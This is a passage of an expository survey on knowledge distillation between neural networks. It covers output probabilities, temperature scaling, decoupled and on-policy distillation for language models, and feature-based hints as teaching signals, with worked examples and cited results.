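# Behavioural and representational knowledge transfer between neural networks: outputs, features, relations and attention as teaching signals

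## What a teacher network can show a student

Knowledge distillation methods train one neural network, the student, on signals from another that is already trained, the teacher. The approach began as a way to make models smaller. In 2006, Rich Caruana and his collaborators trained a single small model to reproduce the averaged predictions of a large set of models, called an ensemble. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and standard form.

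People now use distillation for much more than compression. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, treat it as a general framework in which one model supervises another. The things a student can copy now include the teacher's internal activations, its attention patterns, how it arranges examples relative to one another, and its written reasoning. Researchers disagree about which of these transfers what the teacher has learned.

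### One image and one sentence

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on, so the whole network is a composition of functions:

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}.$$

Take a photograph of a cat and a classifier that knows four classes: cat, fox, dog and rabbit. The pixel values enter the first layer. Every intermediate layer then produces its own activations, the hidden features of that photograph at that depth. The last layer produces four scores, the logits, one for each class. Suppose they are 3.58, 2.30, 1.10 and 0. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total,

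$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)},$$

which gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02, the figures that Fang and colleagues use in their own illustration. The network's label is the class with the largest probability, "cat".

The student can copy several signals from that single pass. The label carries the least information. The four probabilities also show that this particular cat looks more like a fox than like a dog or a rabbit. The hidden features are longer lists, often hundreds or thousands of numbers per layer. An attention map, computed from these features, is a grid that records how strongly a layer responds at each location in the picture. Another signal is the gradient of the output with respect to the input: for every pixel, the rate at which the probability of "cat" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Large values around the ears and small ones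 on the sofa would mean that the classification depends on the ears. A batch of photographs also provides the geometry of the features, meaning which pictures lie close together in the teacher's feature space and which lie far apart.

Language models provide the same signals in a slightly different form. Suppose a model receives the words "The ferry was late because it had lost an". It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes logits over its entire vocabulary for the next token. After "an", most of the probability might fall on "engine", with some on "hour" and "anchor". The model samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure, so the text a user reads consists of these sampled tokens. Each token has hidden features at every layer. Attention is part of the computation in a transformer, the architecture behind most current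 language models. A set of weights determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current one, and at "it" an attention map may put a heavy weight on "ferry". Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts, so gradients are computed with respect to the vectors that represent the input tokens.

### The general loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Distillation adds a term to that number:

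$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D\big(s_T(x),\, s_S(x;\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ scores the student against the correct answers. The signal $s_T(x)$ comes from the teacher on input $x$, $s_S(x;\theta)$ is its counterpart in the student, $D$ measures the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. The teacher's weights normally stay fixed. Methods differ mainly in their choice of $s$ and $D$. If the signal is a layer of hidden features and the teacher's layer is wider than the student's, a small learned map called a projector first brings the student's features to the teacher's dimensions. A method can also use several signals at once. Fang and colleagues, for example, write out a combined loss with separate weights for outputs, features and relations. Researchers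 disagree about which term is responsible for the student's improvement.

For probabilities the usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a student looks at the cat photograph and gives 0.72 to cat, 0.02 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.20 to rabbit. It has the fox and the rabbit the wrong way round. The task loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, comes to 0.33, exactly what the teacher itself would score, so the label gives no hint of the difference. The KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's is 0.41, and training on it pushes the two misplaced probabilities back towards the teacher's.

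KL divergence is not symmetric. With the teacher's distribution in the first position, the loss is large when the student gives little probability to any option to which the teacher gives real weight, so a small student may spread its probability too thinly across all of them. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) cites this as the reason some methods for language models reverse the order, which lets the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely continuations. In the standard order, options that the teacher rates close to zero hardly affect the total, and this matters for what happens inside the student. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and gives these options more influence.

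### Behaviour, representation and access

Surveys usually sort these signals by where in the network they originate. *Knowledge Distillation* (Gou, Yu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes response-based, feature-based and relation-based knowledge. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same three groups but calls them logit, feature and similarity. A coarser division, between behavioural and representational signals, is more relevant to the dispute. Behavioural signals are visible in the teacher's outputs (labels, text and probabilities), while representational signals come from inside the network (hidden features, their geometry and attention maps). This division also determines who can use which signal.

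| Signal | Kind | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen label or generated text | Behavioural | Text only |
| Output probabilities | Behavioural | Probabilities |
| Hidden features and their geometry | Representational | Weights |
| Attention maps | Representational | Weights |
| Gradients with respect to the input | Mixed | Weights |

Gradients fit the scheme badly because they describe behaviour, namely how outputs respond to inputs, but calculating them exactly means working backwards through every layer, which requires the weights. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) class them as functional information that requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals. Someone who could see only the probabilities could estimate a gradient by changing each input value slightly in turn, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels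 would need a separate query for each of its 150,528 values.

The makers of many leading models provide only text. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the practical reality of distilling from GPT-5 or Claude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows how the general loss simplifies in this case. The teacher's distribution is replaced by a target with 1 on the token the teacher produced and 0 everywhere else, and distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's writing. The teacher's distribution is still the underlying target because, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, training on samples from a distribution is equivalent, in expectation, to minimising the KL divergence from it. A student that saw "engine", "hour" and "anchor" in the right proportions over many draws would learn the same thing as one that saw the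 probabilities once, though learning from text is noisier and more expensive.

Some interfaces return more than text but less than the full set of probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) documented an option that returned log probabilities for at most five of the most likely tokens at each position. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced a similar feature for Google's Gemini models, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. Getting the probabilities of all tokens requires public weights or ownership of the model.

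More access to a teacher does not always mean that the student learns more. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a small student, Qwen3-4B, with two teachers: GPT-5.2, through a text-only interface, and the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose logits were available. With only text from the open-weight teacher, fine-tuning on stored answers raised the student's average score on four sets of competition mathematics problems from 15.6% to 17.3%. A method that graded the student's own attempts against rubrics raised it to 45.9%, compared with 56.5% for the teacher. Both methods used only the teacher's text, so nearly all of the difference between their results came from how they used it.

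### Three yardsticks

The obvious measure of a student is its accuracy, the share of unseen inputs it gets right. But a student could become accurate without learning anything particular to its teacher, so researchers also measure fidelity, how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on unseen inputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measures fidelity with top-1 agreement, the fraction of inputs on which teacher and student predict the same label, and average predictive KL, which compares their full predicted distributions.

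Fidelity scores need a control because accurate models often agree even when neither was distilled from the other. Stanton and colleagues imagine three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%, because both are often right. They propose training a second student in the same way from an independent teacher, then checking whether the first student matches the first teacher any better than the second student does.

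For the inside of a network the most common yardstick is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Run the same $n$ examples through both networks and collect the features of one layer from each in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per example and each column centred on zero. In its linear form,

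$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a helpful reading: the score is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' Gram matrices, the tables of inner products between every pair of examples. It runs from 0 to 1, works for layers of different widths, and ignores rotation and uniform scaling of the features.

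Kornblith and colleagues chose not to make CKA invariant to every invertible linear map, because such an index would give all full-rank representations the same score whenever a layer had at least as many neurons as there were examples. CKA still needs a baseline, because a high score can reflect shared architecture without any shared learning. *Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 comparison of language models, reports an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random, untrained weights and only 0.612 between trained ones.

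### Why the yardsticks disagree

Higher fidelity to the teacher can come with lower accuracy. When Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design, more distillation data brought the student closer to its teacher but made it less accurate. This is possible because a student can outscore its teacher only by making different predictions. When the teacher was an ensemble, which had more to teach the student, fidelity and accuracy rose together. Later results also depend on the setting. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the gain from distillation when teacher and student shared an architecture, although fidelity never reached 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between agreement with the teacher and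 student performance, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems.

Even networks with identical outputs can differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so that one picture displays a network's entire behaviour. A network produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and another trained by ordinary gradient descent draw exactly the same skull. Each hidden neuron can also be displayed as a picture, and these pictures look very different in the two networks. The evolved network builds the skull from orderly, reusable parts, while the trained one has the same information in disconnected and tangled pieces. This is a toy domain and the two networks have very different histories, so the example shows that such differences are possible but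 gives little evidence of how common they are.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks mathematically. The output stays the same under any invertible change to the first layer that the second layer undoes, which let them arrange a solution's hidden features in the shape of an elephant. But all solutions with the smallest possible weights share the same pattern of similarities between examples, and networks that are robust to noise in their weights must have task-specific representations. Simulations with nonlinear networks gave consistent results, so the representations in real networks may be less arbitrary than the elephant example suggests.

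For a broad class of models that includes language models, two models with exactly the same output probabilities must have final-layer features that differ only by an invertible linear map, provided the features use all their dimensions. But a student rarely matches its teacher exactly, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models' outputs can be arbitrarily small while their features remain far from any linear match. This is because large internal changes can have little effect on the KL divergence when they alter probabilities near zero. Nielsen and colleagues then proved that a small distance between the logits does guarantee similar features.

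Two networks can also have similar features but very different outputs. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) restored the hidden features of a corrupted language model until their CKA with the teacher's reached about 0.99, yet its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed 100 to 10,000 times higher than the teacher's. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer causes the difference. Han's result is compatible with that rule, because CKA doesn't detect rotations of the features, even though those rotations change what a network's later layers compute.

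### Five answers

Researchers disagree about which signal carries what the teacher has learned, and about how much of it reaches the student. Hinton and colleagues identify knowledge with the mapping from inputs to outputs, so on their view the student should copy the teacher's probabilities. Advocates of feature distillation argue that a student learns more from the intermediate results of the teacher's computation than from its outputs. Relational methods assume that individual features matter less than which examples the teacher places close together. A fourth view puts the knowledge in attention and sensitivity, the parts of an input on which the teacher's answer depends. Sceptics hold that distillation helps mostly as a regulariser, by reducing overfitting, and that it ends up, in the words of Stanton and colleagues, "transferring very limited knowledge from teacher to student".

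## The view that knowledge is the input-output function

Hinton and colleagues define a network's knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors". On this definition, two networks that give the same output for every input have the same knowledge, whatever their size or design, so a student should copy the teacher's outputs. People tend to equate a trained network's knowledge with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Hinton and colleagues suspected that this habit had held back research on distillation, because it makes it hard to see how a model could change its form and keep its knowledge.

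The best argument for this view comes from ensembles. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognisers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified about 58.9% of short audio frames correctly, while their averaged predictions were 61.1% correct. The extra accuracy exists only in the averaged output, not in any single network's weights or hidden features. A single new network of the same size, trained on those averages together with the correct labels, reached 60.8%. In *Dark knowledge*, the slides of a talk on this work, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean advise the audience to forget the ensemble's models and their parameters and to "focus on the function".

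Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil had already acted on the same idea in 2006. According to Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), the three trained small networks on unlabelled data, with ensembles' scores as the only targets. These networks had a thousandth of the ensembles' parameters and were often just as accurate.

Ba and Caruana then tried students with almost none of their teacher's structure, just a single nonlinear hidden layer. The teacher was an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks, which got 18.5% of speech sounds wrong on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. A student with 8,000 hidden units had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the correct labels and 21.6% when trained on the teacher's logits for the same recordings. The latter was slightly better than the 21.9% of a network with three hidden layers and about as many parameters. For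 a student with 400,000 hidden units, training on logits instead of labels reduced the error rate from 23.6% to 20.0%, close to the 19.5% of a single deep convolutional network.

These students had no second or third layer to match the teacher's intermediate features, yet they learned much of what it could do. Ba and Caruana conclude that a function's complexity and the architecture best suited to learning it are different things. Depth still had advantages. The largest shallow student needed about 180 million parameters to approach a convolutional network with 13 million, and on the CIFAR-10 image dataset the students needed one convolutional layer to do well.

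Outputs are also easy to compare. Fang and colleagues point out that two networks of different sizes predict distributions over the same set of classes, but their parameters have no natural one-to-one correspondence. Hidden features have a similar problem even when the sizes match, because rotating them leaves the output unchanged if the next layer undoes the rotation.

### The temperature loss

A correct label identifies one of $N$ classes, so it gives the student at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, or about 3.3 bits for the ten digits. The teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes contain more information, which Hinton and colleagues call dark knowledge. In their example, a classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than its probability of being a carrot.

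The difficulty is that a confident teacher gives all the wrong answers probabilities close to zero. In another example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher gives one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for a different 2 the two figures are swapped. The difference describes the shapes of the two digits, but it has almost no influence on the loss. Caruana's group avoided the problem by training on the logits directly. Hinton and colleagues instead divide the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before applying the softmax. If the teacher's logits are $v_i$ and the student's are $z_i$, the two softened distributions are

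$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/\tau)}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

A teacher with logits 5, 3 and 0 gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 at temperature 1, and the second class is 20 times as probable as the third. At temperature 4 the probabilities are about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. The order is the same, but the two wrong answers now account for almost half of the total, so a student that confuses them incurs a higher loss.

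The student minimises the cross-entropy between the two distributions, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that depends on the teacher. Because the $p_i$ add up to 1, it simplifies to

$$C = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i p_i z_i + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau),$$

and its derivative with respect to one of the student's logits is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,(q_i - p_i).$$

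When $\tau$ is large compared with the logits, $\exp(z_i/\tau)$ is approximately $1 + z_i/\tau$. Suppose also that both sets of logits average zero. The denominators then reduce to $N$, and

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{1+z_i/\tau}{N} - \frac{1+v_i/\tau}{N}\right) = \frac{z_i - v_i}{N\tau^2}.$$

Up to the constant $1/(N\tau^2)$, this is the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i - v_i)^2$. So at high temperature, distillation becomes Caruana's method of minimizing the squared difference between logits.

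The derivation also explains a factor that appears in most implementations. The gradient shrinks as $1/\tau^2$, once because the softmax divides the logits by $\tau$ and again because flatter distributions differ less from each other. Hinton and colleagues therefore multiply the soft-target term by $\tau^2$ when they combine it with the ordinary loss on correct labels, which they compute at temperature 1:

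$$\mathcal{L} = w\,C_{\text{label}} + \tau^2\, C.$$

Without this factor, raising the temperature would also reduce the teacher's influence. A small weight $w$ on the labels gave the best results.

Suppose a student gives logits 5, 0 and 3 where the teacher gives 5, 3 and 0. The student's third logit is too high by 3, so in the high-temperature limit its scaled gradient should be $3/3 = 1$.

| Temperature | Teacher's probabilities | Gradient on the third logit | Gradient times $\tau^2$ |
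|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.01 | 0.113 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.53, 0.32, 0.15 | 0.042 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.37, 0.34, 0.29 | 0.0023 | 0.94 |

Logit matching trains the student to reproduce slightly more than the teacher's function from inputs to probabilities. Ba and Caruana note that the logits 10, 20, 30 and −10, 0, 10 produce identical probabilities, and they count the difference as something a student can learn only from logits. But the difference is a constant added to every class's logit, so it doesn't affect any prediction. Hinton and colleagues remove this constant when they assume that the logits average zero.

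The best temperature can depend on the size of the student. Lower temperatures give less weight to very negative logits, which may be mostly noise because ordinary training hardly constrains them, though they may also contain useful information. Hinton and colleagues compared temperatures on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8, while a student with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. They take this as strong evidence that a student too small to learn everything benefits from ignoring the most negative logits.

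### The student that never saw a 3

The MNIST teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. Its training included images shifted by up to two pixels, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors after ordinary training on unshifted images. When Hinton and colleagues added the teacher's soft targets at temperature 20, the same small network made 74 errors. The soft targets gave it most of the benefit of the shifted images, although its own training data contained none.

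They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student made 206 errors on the full test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised about 87% of the threes without having seen one in training. Most of the errors occurred because training without threes had left the bias for "3", a constant added to that class's logit, much too low. When they raised the bias by 3.5, the student made 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes, so it recognised 98.6% of the threes.

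In a more extreme version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. Its error rate over all ten digits was 47.3%, but it fell to 13.2% when Hinton and colleagues lowered the biases for those two classes by 7.6.

The student could learn about threes because the teacher gave every 2, 5 or 8 some probability of being a 3, and that probability was higher when the digit had a 3-like curve. Hard labels for the same images would have given the student no reason to choose that class. The corrected figures are somewhat inflated because Hinton and colleagues chose the bias that worked best on the test set, but the 87% was measured without any correction.

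The same effect appears in speech recognition. A recogniser trained on the full dataset, roughly 2,000 hours of speech, classified 58.9% of test frames correctly. With 3% of the data and hard labels, the same architecture peaked at 44.5% and then overfitted. With the same 3% and soft targets from the fully trained model, it settled at 57.0%. The teacher had also trained on the other 97%, so its probabilities could pass on regularities that the student's data were too sparse to show. Hinton and colleagues also describe the soft targets as a regulariser, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from transferred knowledge and how much from reduced overfitting.

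Soft targets help partly because they vary less than labels. A label behaves like a single random draw from the true class probabilities of an input, while a good teacher estimates those probabilities directly. Fang and colleagues review a 2021 analysis in which Menon and co-authors make this argument and conclude that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities come closest to the true ones, which may not be the most accurate teacher.

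### Splitting the signal in two

If dark knowledge is what matters, a student should be able to learn from the wrong answers alone. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, tested this by splitting the KL divergence into two parts. Let $c$ be the correct class, and let $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ be the teacher's and student's probabilities for the other classes, rescaled to add up to 1. Every wrong class then has $p_k = (1-p_c)\,\hat p_k$, and substituting this into the KL divergence gives

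$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(b_p\,\|\,b_q)}_{\text{target}} + (1-p_c)\,\underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)}_{\text{non-target}},$$

where $b_p = (p_c,\, 1-p_c)$ and $b_q = (q_c,\, 1-q_c)$ record only how much probability goes to the correct class and how much to all the others together.

In the earlier cat photograph example, the teacher gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02, and the student swaps those for the fox and the rabbit. Both give 0.72 to "cat", so the target part of the loss is zero. The non-target part is 1.48, and multiplying it by its weight of 0.28 gives the 0.41 calculated earlier. If both were 99% sure of the cat and the student made the same mistake about the rest, the weight would be 0.01 and the loss only about 0.015. The standard loss therefore suppresses dark knowledge most strongly on the images the teacher classifies most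 confidently.

Zhao and colleagues trained students on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using each part of the loss separately. For one pair of networks, the student scored 72.50% without a teacher, 73.63% with the standard loss, 68.63% with the target part alone, and 74.26% with the non-target part alone. In three of the four pairs they tested, the student scored higher with the non-target part alone than with the standard loss.

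They interpret the target part as information about how difficult each example is, which adds little when the training images are easy to fit. In line with this, adding the target part to the non-target part raised students' accuracy by 0.85 to 1.51 points when the images were heavily distorted to make them harder to fit, and by 0.64 points when 30% of the labels were wrong.

Decoupled distillation replaces the weight $1-p_c$ with a constant and lets the experimenter set the two parts separately:

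$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DKD}} = \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(b_p\,\|\,b_q) + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q).$$

With both constants at 1, the student above improved from 73.63% to 74.79%, and with $\beta = 8$ it reached 76.32%. Larger teachers sometimes produce worse students, possibly in part because they tend to be more confident, which reduces the weight on the non-target part. Under the standard loss, one small student did worse with a 78.60% teacher than with a 77.51% teacher (75.04% against 75.79%), but under the decoupled loss it did better with the 78.60% teacher (76.45% against 76.00%).

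Later work returned to the question of how much of the dark knowledge is noise. *DeepKD* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the least probable wrong classes as a source of noise. Its method starts with only the few most probable wrong classes and gradually adds more during training. *Rethinking Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2025) cites several other recent methods that learn from logits, some of which match the relations between classes instead of their exact probabilities.

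Class probabilities are limited in object detection, where a network must also locate each object. Zhao and colleagues could not match the best feature-based method with them, and explain that logits cannot transfer knowledge about location. A defender of the functional view could reply that a detector's output includes box coordinates as well as class scores, so copying only the scores leaves out part of the function.

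### Matching the function at more points

If the student's task is to copy a function, the training images are just points at which it samples that function, and their labels don't matter. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) built a training recipe on this idea in *A good teacher is patient and consistent*. Their students minimise only the KL divergence from the teacher and never use the correct labels.

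The recipe requires consistency and patience. Consistency means that teacher and student receive exactly the same version of each image. To save computation, practitioners often calculate the teacher's output once per image and then train the student on random crops. A crop that cuts out the cat still comes with the target "cat", which is wrong. If the teacher processes the same crop, its output is the right target by definition, however distorted the image. Beyer and colleagues could therefore also blend pairs of images, a technique called mixup, to sample the function at inputs that resemble no natural photograph. Patience means training for far more passes over the data than usual.

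The experiments used a large teacher, ResNet-152x2, and a student, ResNet-50, that needs about a tenth of the computation. On only 1,020 flower photographs, students with precomputed targets fitted those targets more closely but did worse on new images, because they had matched the teacher's function at too few points. Consistent students kept improving and didn't overfit even after a million passes over the data. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the student reached 82.31% after 9,600 passes, close to the teacher's 83.0%, and 82.8% with a two-model ensemble as the teacher. Training for as long on ordinary labels gave clearly worse results and eventually led to overfitting, so the long schedule alone doesn't explain the improvement.

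In one experiment, a teacher that classified 37 breeds of cats and dogs supplied probabilities for photographs of food. A student trained only on these photographs and probabilities classified real pets with roughly 30% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing. The teacher's outputs for food photographs evidently contain some information about how it tells breeds apart, although training on pet photographs worked far better.

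High accuracy doesn't prove that these students copied the whole function, because a student can do well while often disagreeing with its teacher, as Stanton and colleagues found. Long training also doesn't help in every setting. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared distilled language models with models trained directly on text. Given enough tokens, distillation with the best choice of teacher only matched ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and with other teachers it did worse. Soft targets may therefore help a student learn more from limited data without leading it to a better function in the end.

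### From sampled text to full probabilities

A language model's function maps each prefix (the text so far) to a distribution over the next token. A student can receive this distribution at several levels of detail.

The simplest method uses text alone. The teacher writes an answer $y$ to each prompt $x$, and the student learns to make every token of that answer more probable. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the loss is

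$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} \log p_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}),$$

where $y_{<n}$ stands for the tokens before position $n$. Each position shows the student one draw from the teacher's distribution. Suppose that after "The ferry was late because it had lost an", the teacher gives "anchor" a probability of 5%. The word would turn up in about one draw in twenty, and it would take some 475 draws to estimate its probability with a standard error of one percentage point. Long prefixes almost never recur exactly, so the student must piece the distribution together from similar contexts.

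With the teacher's full probabilities, the student gets all of this at once. The loss becomes the KL divergence at each position, averaged over the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big).$$

This is expensive to store or transmit. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer comes with 100 million probabilities.

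Top-$k$ distillation is a compromise that keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position. With $k = 20$, the same answer needs 20,000 probabilities, which usually cover most of the plausible continuations but give little information about the rest. The choice of tokens depends on the direction of the KL divergence, as Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains. The standard direction uses the teacher's most probable tokens. The reverse direction uses the student's, so the teacher has to supply probabilities for tokens to which it may assign low probability. An interface that returns only the teacher's few most probable tokens can't always provide these probabilities.

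### Grading the student's own text

In all three methods, when the training text comes from the teacher, the student learns to continue prefixes that the teacher would write, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake can produce a prefix unlike any in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text. The student writes an answer, and the teacher processes that answer and calculates, at every position, its own distribution for the next token. The loss compares the two distributions, an update changes the student's weights, and the improved student writes new answers. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, formulate the loss as

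$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\right].$$

This loss differs from the previous one only in that the student generates $y$ and the divergence $D$ can be chosen freely. The update keeps training stable by treating the sampled text as fixed, ignoring how the student's weights affect which text it generates.

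Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the older T5 models, using a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. On average, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the standard methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. On-policy training with 5% of the summarisation data and no reference summaries beat training on the teacher's full probabilities with the whole dataset. The best divergence depended on the task, and the reverse direction often gave better text but less variety.

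Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a simpler version that needs only one number from the teacher per position. For each token the student has written, the reward is

$$r_n = \log p_T(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}) - \log p_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}).$$

If the student gives a token it sampled a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is −3.7. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. The average reward over the student's samples is the negative reverse KL divergence. In one example, a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, the student did the arithmetic but overlooked the melting. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning received the largest penalties, while the wrong final answer received none because it was predictable from the text before it.

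At each position, this signal carries much less information than a full distribution, but it arrives where the student makes its mistakes. Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own text, but it typically gives one reward for the whole answer and doesn't show which step went wrong.

Thinking Machines Lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 400,000 written solutions, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend, the lab estimates that reaching 70% with more written solutions would have taken about 2 million of them and 9 to 30 times the computation. The Qwen team's figures, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes, come from completed runs. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached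 67.6% after 17,920.

This loss requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Outsiders generally get only text from a closed model, so they can't normally use the loss. They can still have the teacher grade the student's attempts in words, as in the rubric method described earlier.

On-policy distillation has since become a common step in training language models, and it can pass on habits as well as correct answers. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Qwen3.5 student adopted its teacher's shorter reasoning without losing performance, although training used no task reward. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), however, found the token-by-token signal surprisingly brittle on long tasks, according to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post reviewing it. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues,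 2026) notes that it remains unclear when this signal helps or harms a reasoning model.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed. The teacher must have abilities beyond what the student's own training covered, which a higher benchmark score does not guarantee. Teacher and student must also have compatible patterns of thinking. This second condition complicates the simplest form of the functional view, because even if the input-output mapping contains everything the teacher knows, whether a student can learn it from the teacher's probabilities depends partly on how the student already reasons.

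## The view that knowledge lies in the hidden features

A network's output contains very little of the computation that produced it. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 28 layers, computes 3,584 numbers per layer for every token, or about 100,000 in all. When it answers a multiple-choice question with five options, it reduces those numbers to five probabilities. Advocates of feature distillation argue that a student trained only on these probabilities has to work out the rest itself, and would learn more by also copying the intermediate results. In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) compare ordinary distillation to memorising the final answer to a mathematical proof without understanding the derivation. When they distilled a small GPT-2 model on outputs alone, it came close to its teacher at the last layer but differed markedly in the hidden layers.

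However many activations a hidden layer has, it can't contain more information about a photograph than the pixels do, because the network computes every layer from those pixels. Training makes some of that information easier to use. No simple formula can find a cat in raw pixels, but a weighted sum of the activations in a good hidden layer may be enough. The case for features is therefore that they hold useful information in an accessible form, including some that the output layer discards.

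### FitNets

The idea entered distillation with Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, who wanted students that were deeper than their teachers but much thinner, with fewer channels per layer. Such networks were very hard to train at the time. Their solution was to choose a middle layer of the teacher, the hint layer, and train a middle layer of the student, the guided layer, to predict it. If $u(x)$ stands for the teacher's features at the hint layer and $v(x)$ for the student's at the guided layer, the loss is

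$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(x) - r(v(x)) \rVert^2.$$

The function $r$, which Romero and colleagues call the regressor, is an early form of projector.

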